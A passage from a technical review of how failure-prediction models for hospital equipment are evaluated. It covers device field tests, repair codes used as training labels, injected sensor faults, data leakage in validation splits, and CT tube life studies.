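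Of 34 products, 33 passed and one, a suction pump, failed the power test. The result surprised Asma and colleagues, who concluded that faults might emerge only after longer use in real clinical settings, especially where many people handle the equipment.

The tests could detect lasting damage but not temporary errors, because the testers took their measurements after normal conditions had returned. A temperature sensor that read three degrees too high at 50 °C and then recovered would have passed, but in a hospital it would give a prediction model wrong readings each time the ward became hot.

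### Handling, accessories and cleaning

The same products did much worse in usability tests. Asma and colleagues asked 127 clinicians in Texas and Malawi to carry out typical tasks, such as starting an infusion at a given rate. Fourteen of 37 products failed to meet the usability requirements, including five of the six syringe pumps.

The team then monitored 2,457 devices in 65 newborn wards in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. Dealers received 337 failure reports by the end of 2022, and average uptime was 99%. Many failures had both environmental and usage causes. Ten phototherapy lamps gave too little light, and the manufacturer responded with instructions for cleaning them and securing loose connections. Staff often lost a valve while cleaning suction pumps, and the alarm batteries of radiant warmers ran down in storage.

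In New Delhi, patients pulled on the probes that measure blood oxygen, and staff damaged beds and pump stands while moving them to clean the ward. Staff also left gel on defibrillator pads, forced probe connectors together the wrong way and broke screens by stacking monitors. Gupta and colleagues estimate that training could resolve about 40% of the problems they observed.

Accessories often broke while the main device still worked. One manufacturer supplied spare probes and blood-pressure cuffs with its monitors, so staff could replace broken ones immediately. A model that uses only the monitor's output may be unable to distinguish a broken probe from a failed monitor, because both remove the signal. The hospital needs to know which one failed so that staff can replace the probe or have the monitor repaired.

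Low use can make equipment look more reliable than it is. The New Delhi suction machines were out of order less than 5% of the time, but staff hardly used them because most ward cubicles had suction outlets in the wall. If those outlets failed and staff relied on the machines, a model trained on the old records would probably underestimate the risk of breakdown.

Small errors in use rarely reach repair records. For *Incidence and root cause analysis of near‐miss events*, Seong, Oh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 58 intensive-care nurses at a South Korean hospital about errors that involved five kinds of equipment but had not harmed a patient. The nurses recalled an average of 2.11 near misses per device type per year. Intravenous lines had the highest average, 4.12, and blood-oxygen monitors the lowest, 0.89, but the differences between device types were not statistically significant.

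These numbers are rough because they depend on memory, and more experienced nurses reported more events. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 12.53 for answers between 0 and 30 with an average of 2.11, which is impossible because the standard deviation of such answers can be at most about 8.

Over half of the nurses chose a heavy patient load as a cause. Frequent device malfunctions were chosen by 57% for blood-oxygen monitors and 60% for heart monitors, but these were largely sensors or leads coming off the patient. Seong and colleagues define a use error as one that happens without a malfunction, yet nurses described many of these events as malfunctions. Repair records have the same problem, because a detached lead can count as a fault in the device, the accessory or the way someone attached it.

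### Errors in device sensors and pumps

*Precision and reliability study of hospital infusion pumps* (Silva, Araújo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. In one, an Iranian team tested 50 pumps of four brands. Most delivered fluid at a rate 10–20% off the setting, and some were off by more than 20%. A badly positioned drop detector, the sensor that counts drops to check the flow, added up to 25% to the error, and unsuitable tubing or syringes added 10–20%.

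The height of a syringe pump also affects its accuracy. A Brazilian team placed three pumps level with the end of the infusion line, 30 cm above it and 30 cm below it. After two hours the error reached 20.1%, and height had more influence at 0.5 ml per hour than at 10 ml per hour. A nurse can therefore change a pump's output by moving it to a higher shelf, even if no part has worn out. If the pump's log contains only the programmed rate, the change will not appear in the model's data.

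These studies measured delivery errors, only some of which came from a sensor. They also don't establish whether the sensors drifted, which would require repeatedly checking the same sensor against a reference over months. Drift rates for ventilator flow sensors or oxygen sensors would be more useful to someone designing a model, but they can't be inferred from the pump figures.

Maintenance records show that sensors deteriorate and that users may not notice. In the trade magazine *24x7* in 2018, the clinical engineer Binseng Wang listed oxygen sensors among the parts with a known pattern of wear. He gave patient monitors that have lost their calibration as an example of a hidden failure, which a technician can find only with special tests or equipment.

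Some devices lack a sensor that would detect a fault. *Providing oxygen to children and newborns*, an assessment of hospitals in southwest Nigeria, found concentrators with faulty sieve beds and no low-oxygen alarm. Staff did not know the oxygen was of poor quality. In Papua New Guinea, Duke and colleagues gave health workers handheld analysers to check that concentrators produced more than 85% oxygen. Without such checks, a concentrator could deliver poor-quality oxygen for months while its record showed normal operation.

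### How repair codes become training labels

Hospitals record most equipment faults as work orders. When technicians finish a job, they describe it and may choose a code for its cause. To label training data, a developer can match each work order to the device's sensor data by serial number and date, but the labels then depend on what the codes mean.

Binseng Wang proposes 11 codes, which he and his colleagues tested on tens of thousands of devices. The table lists six groups of these codes and their likely value to a model that predicts hardware failure.

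| Code | Examples | Value as a label |
|---|---|---|
| Unpreventable failure | An electronic component fails at random | A real failure, but perhaps without warning signs |
| Predictable failure | An oxygen sensor wears out | A real failure that is likely to have warning signs |
| Failure induced by use | Someone drops the device, or the power supply fluctuates | Mixes accidents with effects of the surroundings |
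| Accessory or battery failure | A finger probe breaks, or a battery no longer holds its charge | Depends on which parts the model covers |
| Hidden failure | A monitor loses its calibration | A real failure, but with an unknown starting date |
| No problem found | A technician cannot reproduce the reported fault | Unknown |

A model cannot predict that someone will drop a pump, but it might learn from a series of voltage surges. If both events have the code for use-induced failure, the developer has to read the technicians' notes to separate them. Each work order also has only one code, for the most serious cause, so when a device has both a worn part and a damaged case, the code records only one of them.

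Codes can also record the repair instead of its cause. A reader of Wang's article gives the example of an infusion pump that breaks when nurses pull the tubing out forcefully. The manufacturer's service report lists only the replaced assembly, so the hospital is likely to record a component failure. A model would then search the earlier sensor data for signs of wear that don't exist.

In *Evidence-based medical equipment management*, Iadanza, Gonnelli and colleagues (2019) applied the codes to 13 types of equipment at a hospital in Florence. They read the service reports for 2012–2016 one by one and consulted technicians about ambiguous cases. They still had to exclude 14% of the data because the reports lacked enough detail.

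The most common type of failure differed between devices. Batteries caused 60% of the repair calls for defibrillators in 2015, while accessories were the largest category for surgical tables. A model trained on all defibrillator failures would learn mostly to predict battery failures, and could become much less useful if the hospital began to replace batteries earlier.

The effect of equipment age also differed between hospitals. In New Delhi, monitors less than six years old had less than 10% downtime, far below the average for all monitors. Iadanza and colleagues found no clear relationship between age and failure rate in Florence. They suspected that false alarms from users had hidden a relationship, but removing those calls for some types of equipment made little difference. A model that relied on equipment age in one of these hospitals might perform poorly in the other.

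### When technicians find no problem

Iadanza and colleagues analysed 3,581 repair calls from operating rooms and intensive care, of which 684 (19%) ended with the code "no problem found". This share averaged about 20% for ventilators and 26% for anaesthesia machines.

Such a call may follow a use error, such as a wrong setting that disappears when the technician restarts the device. But Binseng Wang warns against assuming this, since some faults are intermittent. A cracked joint on a circuit board may lose contact only when warm, so the device passes its test in a cool workshop. Static electricity in dry winter air or interference from a neighbouring machine can also stop a device that otherwise works.

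Technicians also use the code when a scheduled inspection finds nothing wrong, which was the result of 93% of defibrillator inspections in Florence in 2016. A developer who combined the two kinds of work order would mix unexplained complaints with evidence that devices were working properly.

Even among repair calls, "no problem found" can't be reliably labelled as either normal operation or failure. If half of the 684 such calls in Florence involved real faults and all the other repair codes were correct, labelling every "no problem found" call as normal operation would miss 342 of 3,239 real failures, or 11%. Labelling them all as failures would add 342 false ones, making 10% of the failure labels wrong.

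How much harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. Let *p*(*x*) be the true risk of failure for a set of readings *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be the chance that technicians confirm a real failure. If they never record a failure that did not happen, the risk that a model learns from the labels is

*q*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

If technicians confirm 80% of failures under all conditions, every predicted risk will be a fifth too low, but the model will still rank devices correctly. The ranking can go wrong when some faults are harder to confirm than others. Suppose the true risk for a ventilator is 10% in a hot ward and 5% in a cool one. Technicians confirm 90% of the failures from the cool ward but only 30% of those from the hot ward, because many of the hot-ward faults do not recur in the workshop. The labels imply risks of 3% in the hot ward and 4.5% in the cool one, so a model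 trained on them will wrongly rank the hot ward as safer.

A test on other records from the same workshop would not expose the mistake, because the test labels would contain the same error. Repeat calls could help reveal it. If a ventilator comes back three times in a month with the same complaint, there is good reason for a developer to label the earlier calls as uncertain and for a technician to test the ventilator at the ward's temperature.

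## Laboratory tests with corrupted data

Hospital records rarely show when a sensor began to malfunction or how large its error was. Researchers can instead add artificial sensor errors to data, a method called fault injection. They choose the type, size and timing of each error, so they can compare a model's results with and without it.

### Six common faults

Adams and colleagues released software that injects six kinds of fault. The examples in the table are for a CT tube.

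| Fault | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a straight line, so the error grows over time | An ageing thermocouple reads a little higher each month |
| Offset | Adds a constant | A replacement thermocouple reads five degrees too high |
| Missing output | Replaces the readings with blanks | A cable breaks |
| Stuck value | Gives every reading the same value | The logger keeps repeating an old temperature |
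| Gaussian noise | Adds random errors from a normal distribution | Electrical interference disturbs the signal |
| Uniform noise | Adds random numbers between 0 and 1 | Interference pushes readings up by varying amounts |

The uniform noise ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so adding it also shifts the data upward. A model that used only averages would tolerate the Gaussian noise but not the uniform noise.

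Many models cannot calculate with missing values, so the software has to fill the gaps, and the harm depends partly on how they are filled. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) tested several methods on sensor data from a nuclear fusion device. Repeating the last valid reading removed nearly all the harm from randomly missing values. But this method turns missing output into a stuck value. If a scanner's network link failed for three days while its tube deteriorated, the model would receive the same normal-looking temperature throughout.

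### The hydraulic-actuator experiment

Adams and colleagues tested two of the six faults, offset and Gaussian noise, on public data from a hydraulic actuator. The data contain 2,205 observations from 17 sensors, including six for pressure and four for temperature. The models had to identify the condition of four components: the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. Each component had three or four possible states. The pump, for example, could have no leak, a small leak or a severe one.

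The team compared a classification tree with a random forest, which combined 100 such trees. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average pressure exceeds a certain level. Both models used the mean of each sensor's readings, the variance, or both, and the team kept a third of the observations for testing. With clean data and both features, the forest was right at least 98% of the time for every component and the tree at least 93%. The weakest result was 81%, for a tree that used only variances to classify the accumulator.

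The team then corrupted one sensor throughout the training data, trying each of the 17 in turn. Accuracy barely changed, even with the largest faults. The sensors probably provide overlapping information, so a model can do without one of them. A leaking pump, for example, is likely to affect several pressures and flows. However, the published results are averages over all 17 sensors, which could hide the loss of an important one. If corrupting one sensor cut accuracy by 34 percentage points and corrupting any of the others had no effect, the average would fall by only two points.

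Corrupting several sensors did more damage. How much depended on the fault and the feature, as the mathematics of means and variances predicts.

| Features used | Noise in several sensors | Offset in several sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Little effect until more than 10 sensors are faulty | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Variance | Accuracy falls almost immediately | Little or no effect |
| Both | Accuracy falls slowly | Accuracy falls slowly |

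The entries for noise in the mean and variance describe tests that corrupted the least important sensors first. Starting with the most important ones gave a similar pattern. The single tree generally lost accuracy sooner than the forest. Adams and colleagues suggest using both features when nobody knows which fault to expect, although this conflicts with efforts to keep models small and limit the computation they need.

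The experiment corrupted the training data and tested the models on clean data, as if a manufacturer had developed a model on a test rig with bad sensors and then installed it on machines with good ones. When a sensor fails after deployment, the training data are clean and the readings in use are faulty. A model trained on data from a noisy sensor can learn to rely on the other sensors instead. A model trained on clean data has already learned how much weight to give each sensor, and that weight stays the same when the sensor fails. The actuator results therefore do not show that a hospital's model would still work after losing one thermocouple.

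### Faults that begin after training

Tests that corrupt the data a finished model receives are closer to a sensor failure in use. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on six types of model, using nine datasets. The models estimate something hard to measure, such as a battery's state of charge or a person's heart rate, from other readings. The ten faults tested included scaling errors, brief spikes and saturation, in which a sensor cannot register values beyond a limit. The researchers corrupted one input at a time at 20 levels of severity, with offsets of up to three standard deviations.

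Every model did worse in at least one setting than always predicting the average of the training data. In one example, an offset in the pulse signal caused large errors in the estimated heart rate, although the other five sensors worked normally. One faulty sensor can therefore make predictions much less accurate when the fault begins after training. The results differ from those for the actuator partly because Brandt and colleagues looked for the worst case, while Adams and colleagues averaged over sensors. In both studies, combining many trees helped. Brandt and colleagues also tried three ways of training a neural network to withstand faults, but all three made it less accurate on clean data.

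A model's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted data. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, trained forecasting models on clean data and tested them with eight sensor faults. On data from a wind turbine, two models were slightly more accurate than a third when the sensors worked, but the third had the lowest error when each model was tested with the fault that harmed it most. Noise usually did the most harm when the models forecast a single quantity, such as the turbine's power, while missing or stuck data usually did more when they forecast every sensor's readings. A training method that made models more robust in single-quantity forecasting made them less robust on one of the datasets when they forecast every sensor, so a hospital could not assume that a method that helped with another task would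 work for its scanners.

### Remaining-useful-life models

Much of the research on remaining useful life uses C-MAPSS, a set of simulated aircraft engines that NASA ran to failure. Researchers measure engine life in cycles and usually report error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 20 means predictions are typically wrong by about 20 cycles, with large errors counting more than small ones.

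In *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations*, Zhuang, Shu and colleagues (2026) removed 50%, 70% or 90% of the readings at random. They also added longer gaps and small errors in the recorded times. Their model assumes that wear tends to continue while data are missing. The table compares it with the weakest alternative they tested, a standard neural network for sequences combined with a statistical method for filling gaps. The simple engines have one operating condition and one type of fault, and the complex ones have six conditions and two types of fault.

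| Readings removed | Simple engines, standard network | Simple engines, new model | Complex engines, standard network | Complex engines, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.1 | 16.7 | 27.2 | 17.1 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 19.2 |
| 90% | 38.5 | 19.4 | 42.1 | 22.2 |

*RMSE in cycles; lower is better.*

The new model lost much less accuracy as data disappeared. However, the comparison starts with half the readings already missing, so it does not show how much removing the first half reduced accuracy. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (Akbari Pour, Bijarchi and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of 10.8 cycles for the simple engines and 12.4 for the complex ones without deliberately removing data. That study used a different model, so the gap between its errors and those measured with missing data is only a rough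 guide to the harm. Zhuang and colleagues say they corrupted the data at prediction time, but do not make clear whether the models were also trained on corrupted data. If they were, the results would understate the effect of an unexpected fault.

A model's error depends on the test settings and the pattern of gaps as well as the share of readings missing. With half the readings missing, the new model's error for the simple engines fell from 16.7 cycles to 12.3 under another research group's settings. On a newer set of simulated engines, the model's error was 7.4 cycles under the basic level of corruption. Making the gaps three times as frequent raised it to 16.1, while making them four times as long raised it only to 8.4, although the longer gaps should have removed more data. A scanner whose connection drops briefly every day might therefore cause larger errors than one that goes offline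 for a single long period.

The effect of missing data also depends on which readings are lost. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) set the most influential 20% of readings to zero for 40 of the simple engines, to check whether two methods had identified the influential readings correctly. Predicted life changed by about 35 cycles on average, more than twice the model's usual error of 15.5. A random fault would usually have a smaller effect, but the failure of a sensor the model relied on heavily could have an effect nearly as large. In a different network, setting the same share of readings to zero changed the prediction by only 13 cycles when the readings were selected by a less reliable method.

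These engines are simulated and have complete records up to failure, and their cycles do not translate into days of CT scanning. Researchers can use the tests to compare ways of handling missing data, but not to estimate how many days of warning a hospital would lose.

### A surgical stapler in simulated use

Researchers can also introduce faults into the machine rather than the sensor. *Comparative Study of Generative Models for Early Detection of Failures* (Sadanandan, Arghavani Nobar and Behzadan, 2023) examines a powered stapler that surgeons use to join tissue in keyhole operations. Medtronic, a medical device company, supplied recordings of the motor's current, taken 1,000 times a second during simulated use in a laboratory. The recordings included artificial anomalies, which the testers had confirmed with a high-speed camera.

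The team trained three models on normal recordings to flag departures from the normal pattern. A hidden Markov model, which treats the stapler as switching between unseen states, had a recall of 82%. Two kinds of neural network that learn to reproduce normal data had recalls of 95% and 97%. All three models had a precision of 100%, which would mean they raised no false alarms.

However, each model's accuracy was exactly the same as its recall. If a model misses some faults but raises no false alarms, the two can be equal only when the test contains no normal recordings. For example, a model that catches 82 of 100 faulty recordings and raises no false alarms on 100 normal ones has a recall of 82% but an accuracy of 91%. The paper describes the test set in one passage as containing only faulty recordings, and in another as also including a fifth of the normal ones. If it contained only faulty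 recordings, precision was certain to be 100% and is not evidence that the models avoid false alarms.

The study also cannot show that the models would work for different surgeons or tissues. Thick tissue probably makes the motor draw more current, which a model trained on laboratory material could misclassify as a fault. Pausing while firing the staples would also change the length and shape of the recording. The study gives one set of results for all the stapler recordings, with no breakdown by operator or material. A robustness test would train the models on some surgeons' operations and test them on other surgeons', and do the same for tissue types. It would also need normal recordings from difficult operations, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

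### Two tests of patient models

Laboratory tests of models that use patient data appear to give conflicting results. Hearn, Van den Eynde and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Quality Degradation on Prediction Models Generated From Continuous Activity* that a model could tolerate a good deal of data corruption. The model, a random forest, used a day of heart-rate and step-count recordings from 21 healthy young men to predict an index comparing the rise in a man's heart rate during heavy exercise with the rise expected for his age.

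The study corrupted the data with noise, gaps, bias (an offset) or all three together, in 75 steps of increasing severity. The model's error stayed about the same up to 20–30% corruption. The model became no better than guessing the average when corruption reached 80% for noise, 50% for gaps and 35% for all three together. Bias alone had no effect at any level, even at 150%.

The result for bias follows from the study's design. At each step, the study corrupted the whole dataset and then built a new model from it, training on two-thirds of the men and testing on the remaining third, in rotation. Both the training and test data therefore contained the bias. If every heart rate reads 16 beats per minute too high, a tree that divided the men at 80 beats will divide them at 96 after retraining, with the same men on each side. Inputs that measure variation, such as the standard deviation, do not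 change. Without retraining, the original tree would put a man with a true rate of 70 on the wrong side, because his reading would be 86. The study thus shows that a model can adapt to a bias shared by every device, but not that it would tolerate a watch that began to read too high after training.

The limit of 20–30% also applies only to models rebuilt on the corrupted data. These models had little accuracy to lose, because even with clean data their RMSE was only 7% lower than that of guessing the average (0.079 versus 0.085). The study also filled gaps in an unusual way, replacing missing heart rates with 35 beats per minute and missing intervals between beats with 500 milliseconds, which corresponds to 120 beats per minute. The same gap therefore looked like a very slow pulse in one input and a fast one in another.

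*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that estimate the risk of dying in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data react when a patient is in danger. For most tests, the team took the records of five survivors with healthy vital signs and changed one or more signs to dangerous values. They created 177,507 test cases in all. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries, but performance varied widely.

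| Model | Cases recognised with one dangerous vital sign | Cases recognised with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Neural network for sequences | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Similar network that first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression did badly partly because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as an input increases. It cannot learn from the breathing rate alone that very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. The neural networks can represent such a pattern, but their training data contained few extreme values. Giving more weight to patients who died, or creating artificial examples of them, did not solve the problem.

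The study is better evidence that the models miss some dangerous conditions than of how many patients they would miss. Its tests do not support the claim in Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, that current models would miss 66% of critical injuries in hospitals. The team trained the models on research datasets, and the test patients were artificial. Changing one vital sign while leaving the others healthy can produce combinations that rarely occur in real patients. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the team labelled the others using normal ranges from the medical literature. A case with persistently dangerous values counted as a death, although a real patient with those values might survive.

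The two studies measure different qualities, so they do not contradict each other. Pias and colleagues distinguish robustness (resisting small disturbances in the data) from responsiveness (reacting to substantial changes in the patient). A model that gave everyone the same risk would be perfectly stable under noise but would miss every emergency. A CT tube model faces the same conflict, because it should ignore a thermocouple that reads 20 degrees too high but react if the oil really becomes 20 degrees hotter. A useful laboratory test would include both situations, counting false alarms when the sensor is wrong and missed failures when the oil is hotter.

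### Faults that coincide with heat or heavy use

Fault injection is good at isolating one cause of error. Windmann and colleagues changed the readings that a model received but not the true outcome, so any increase in error came from the injected fault. Researchers can also repeat a rare fault thousands of times and find the severity at which a model stops being useful, which no hospital could do with working scanners.

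Controlled corruption of the data also removes links between faults in real equipment. A heavy scanning list heats a CT tube, wears it out and may also loosen its thermocouple. The sensor is then most likely to fail when its readings matter most. Suppose a model detects 80% of tube failures with a working sensor and 40% with a faulty one, and the sensor is faulty on 5% of days. If the sensor faults occur at random, overall recall is 78%. If heavy use causes both tube and sensor faults, so that half of all tube failures fall on days when the sensor is faulty, recall drops to 60%. A test that injected the sensor fault on random days would miss most of this loss.

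Zhuang and colleagues made sensor noise increase as an engine wore out. This raised their model's error from 7.4 to 12.2 cycles on the newer engines, and doubling the strength of the link between wear and noise made almost no further difference. Most of the other tests applied faults without regard to the condition of the machine or patient. Windmann and colleagues injected one type of fault at a time and excluded changes in the underlying process, faults that trigger other faults, and cases in which a system acts on its own wrong forecast, as a CT scanner would if it stopped scanning because of a false temperature reading.

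Tests with injected faults also do not measure how often each fault happens in practice. Windmann and colleagues used standard severities to compare datasets, but warn that the same severity may represent different physical errors in different sensors. They recommend checking a model against recorded faults from the system where it will run. For a CT scanner, work orders for replaced thermocouples could identify some periods when a sensor was faulty, and engineers could run the readings from those periods through the model. They would still have to estimate when each fault began, because a work order gives the date of the repair.

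## Retrospective studies of scanners and other equipment

A retrospective study tests a model on records that equipment has already produced. The hot summers, busy weeks and lost data in these records are real, unlike injected faults. Researchers train the model on part of the records and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the rest. The meaning of the result depends on how they divide the records. If the test days come from the same scanner and months as the training days, the conditions are almost the same, and a high score is weak evidence that the model would stay accurate when conditions change.

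### What each split tests

In random validation, researchers assign individual records to the training or test set by chance. In k-fold cross-validation, a common version, they divide the records into k parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this until they have tested it on every part. Temporal validation tests the model on data from a later period than its training data. Leave-one-device-out validation trains it on data from all devices but one, tests it on data from the remaining device, and repeats this for each device. External validation tests it on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

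| Design | What is new to the model | Question it answers for a CT model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual records | Can it classify missing days from scanners and months it already knows? |
| Temporal | A later period | Will it still work next year on the same scanners? |
| Leave-one-device-out | A device | Will it work on another scanner at the same hospital? |
| External | An institution | Will it work at a different hospital? |

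Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to choose a data split only after deciding what will be new when the model is in use. Repeating an unsuitable split many times gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. They also warn against counting each record as a separate case. If 30 people supply 600 segments of brain recordings, a claim about new people still rests on 30 cases. Similarly, 100,000 readings from one X-ray tube count as one case when the claim is about new tubes.

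A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. A leave-one-device-out test can train a model on records from 2023 and test it on a scanner from 2021, so it may not measure the effect of time. External validation changes the staff, rooms, equipment and repair records at once, so if accuracy falls, the test alone does not show why.

The way data are split into training and test sets can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) used magnetic field readings from smartphones carried through an old silver mine to train models to recognise locations. It trained 112 versions of the model under three splits. Median precision, averaged over the locations, was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both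 the phone and the person carrying it were new. Recognising a place is a different task from predicting a failure, but hospital models also have to cope with new devices and new users.

A random split can also lead developers to choose the wrong inputs. In a second mine, Platte and colleagues found that adding the phone's tilt raised median precision by 0.01 with a random split, but lowered it by 0.20 on a new phone and by 0.17 with a new person. People probably hold their phones in different ways, so tilt would help a model recognise a familiar walk but make it less accurate on an unfamiliar one. A hospital's code number could have the same effect in a model of equipment failure.

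### How neighbouring windows leak information

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during training. Failure-prediction models are prone to it because developers usually cut sensor records into overlapping windows. If each window contains *L* readings and starts *s* readings after the previous one, the share of readings that two neighbours have in common is

(*L* − *s*) / *L*

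The preferred model of Wang and colleagues used mainly five-day windows. If each window starts a day after the last, neighbouring windows share four of their five days. Together they cover six days, and if daily temperatures were independent, the highest would fall on a shared day two-thirds of the time, giving both windows the same maximum. Real temperatures change gradually, which makes the windows even more alike. If researchers assigned such windows at random to five folds, 96% of test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

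Platte and colleagues used windows of up to 700 readings. Windows of that length shared 99.86% of their data when they started one reading apart. Under the random split, median precision was 0.256 lower when windows started 100 readings apart instead of two. Part of this drop came from having fewer windows to train on, so it does not measure leakage alone.

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that forecasting errors looked smaller when researchers created windows before dividing the data, especially with 10-fold cross-validation. Ten consecutive blocks have nine boundaries where windows can overlap, compared with one for a single split by date. Dividing the data first and creating windows within each part removes the overlap.

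Other steps can leak information even when windows do not overlap. If developers choose inputs by their correlation with failure across the whole dataset, the test outcomes have influenced the model. If they duplicate rare failures to balance the classes before splitting the data, the same failure can appear in both the training and test sets.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) examined tests of models that diagnose faults in bearings. Researchers often train these models on some operating conditions and test them on others. Information can still leak between the two sets if they include the same physical bearing, because a model can recognise the bearing instead of the fault. In one dataset, two kinds of split that shared bearings gave almost 100% accuracy. Putting different bearings in each set prevents this leakage, although a model may still pick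 up accidental differences in how researchers collected the data.

Overlap also makes results look more certain than they are. A recording cut with 75% overlap yields about four times as many test windows as one cut with no overlap, but *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that the number of independent tests does not grow fourfold, even when the test subjects are new to the model. A confidence interval that treats each window as a separate case will be too narrow.

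### CT arcing: a test on a familiar scanner

Wang and colleagues monitored 11 CT scanners at West China Hospital in Chengdu for a year, but only three had arcing data. Those three provided 766 observations, of which only 33 showed arcing. The preferred model had 79% accuracy and 77% recall, but how far to trust these figures depends on how the team split the observations into training and test sets.

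The study used five-fold cross-validation. Because the arcing cases fell within a few months, splitting all the data by date would have left some folds with no arcing. The researchers therefore split the ordinary observations into five blocks in date order, grouped arcing cases from adjacent days into bundles, and assigned the bundles to folds at random. Bundling sensibly kept neighbouring arcing days together, but the model could still train on days both before and after the ones it had to classify. A test fold could also combine ordinary days from one season with arcing days from another, which would let a model use signs of the season to separate them.

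The team compared two ways of using data from the three scanners. When all three supplied training and test data, the same type of model had 88% recall, 34% precision and an AUROC of 0.82. The preferred version was tested only on CT1, the scanner with most of the arcing cases. It had lower recall but higher precision (45%) and a higher AUROC (0.88). CT1 also supplied training data, so this was not a test on a new device.

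Another weakness of the second arrangement is that the other two scanners added only their arcing cases to the training data, with no ordinary days. If one of them normally ran hotter than CT1, the model could learn to treat its usual temperature as a sign of arcing. The model might then raise alarms constantly on that scanner, and testing on CT1 would not reveal the problem.

The reported figures may also be optimistic because the team used the same five folds to choose the window lengths and thresholds and to measure performance. Baygin and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation in this situation, which uses an inner set of folds to choose the settings and a separate outer set to measure performance.

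The small number of arcing cases also makes the recall estimate imprecise. Even if all 33 had been independent test cases, a recall of about 77% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. Arcing on consecutive days probably has a common cause, so the true uncertainty is larger. Wang and colleagues argue that their dataset is big enough because the model's error stopped falling as they added training data. This suggests that more data of the same kind would not help much, but it does not show that the model would work on a scanner outside the dataset.

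The model's "idle" input is also a problem for studying usage, because it cannot distinguish an unused scanner from a failure of the monitoring system. With a five-day window, one lost day marks five consecutive windows as idle, even if the scanner was busy throughout. Testing on a random split would not reveal this confusion if similar network faults occurred in both the training and test data. If the hospital then repaired its network, the input would mean something different, because most of the remaining gaps would be real idle days. If the data collector sent a regular signal whether or not the scanner was in use, a developer could record idle days and lost data separately.

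The study is reasonable evidence that sensor data from CT1 contained signs of arcing during that year. It did not test whether a model could detect those signs a year later or on a scanner it had not been trained on.

### CT tube life: six tubes and a 30-day limit

Chen and colleagues used a stricter split. They had complete records of six tubes from six scanners, also at West China Hospital. They trained their model on five tubes and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each tube had been the test case once. They compared it with five other models, including a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard neural network for sequences.

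The main measure was R-squared, which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the tube's average value. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The table also shows the proposed model's mean absolute error and an estimate of the error from always predicting 30 days.

| Tube | Length of record (days) | R-squared, LSTM | R-squared, proposed model | Average error, proposed model (days) | Average error, always "30" (days) |
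|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 611 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1,432 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 927 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 262 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 473 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The LSTM's results show how much performance can vary between tubes of similar equipment in one hospital. The LSTM explained about half of the variation on tube 1 but did no better than predicting the average on tube 5. Pooling the results of all six tubes into one score would hide this difference. The proposed model was more consistent, with values from 0.63 to 0.86.

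Its average error of 0.46 days sounds remarkably precise, but the study's 30-day cap on remaining life accounts for much of that precision. A model that always answered "30" would make no error until the last 30 days. During those days its error would grow from 0 to 30, an average of 15. Over a record of *T* days, its average error would be

30 × 15 / *T* = 450 / *T*

For the six tubes this comes to about 0.77 days on average, assuming the readings were spread evenly over each record. A useless model would thus appear accurate to within a day. The LSTM did worse than this on every tube, with an average error of 1.25 days.

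R-squared is harder to inflate in this way, since always predicting "30" gives a value slightly below zero, but it does not show how well a model counts down. A model that identified the final 30 days perfectly but then predicted "15" every day until the tube failed would have an R-squared of about 0.74, close to the proposed model's average of 0.77. The published graphs show that the proposed model did follow the decline, which its R-squared alone does not establish.

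The model was least reliable, in relative terms, in a tube's final days, when accuracy matters most to a hospital. With about five days or fewer left, its relative error sometimes exceeded 200%. These peaks must be overestimates, because an underestimate cannot be off by more than 100% unless the model predicts a negative remaining life. For a tube with three days left, the model could have predicted more than nine. A hospital that relied on this prediction and needed a week to obtain a new tube would have ordered it too late. Reporting errors separately for tubes with 30, 14, 7 and 3 days left would be more useful than reporting one average over several years.

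Leakage is also possible. The team rescaled each input between its minimum and maximum, then kept inputs that correlated strongly with remaining life, but the paper does not make clear whether they repeated these steps using only the five training tubes. If they rescaled using each tube's own lifetime maximum, a running total of scans would rise from 0 and reach 1 exactly at failure. The model would then have an indicator of remaining life that nobody could calculate while the tube was still working.

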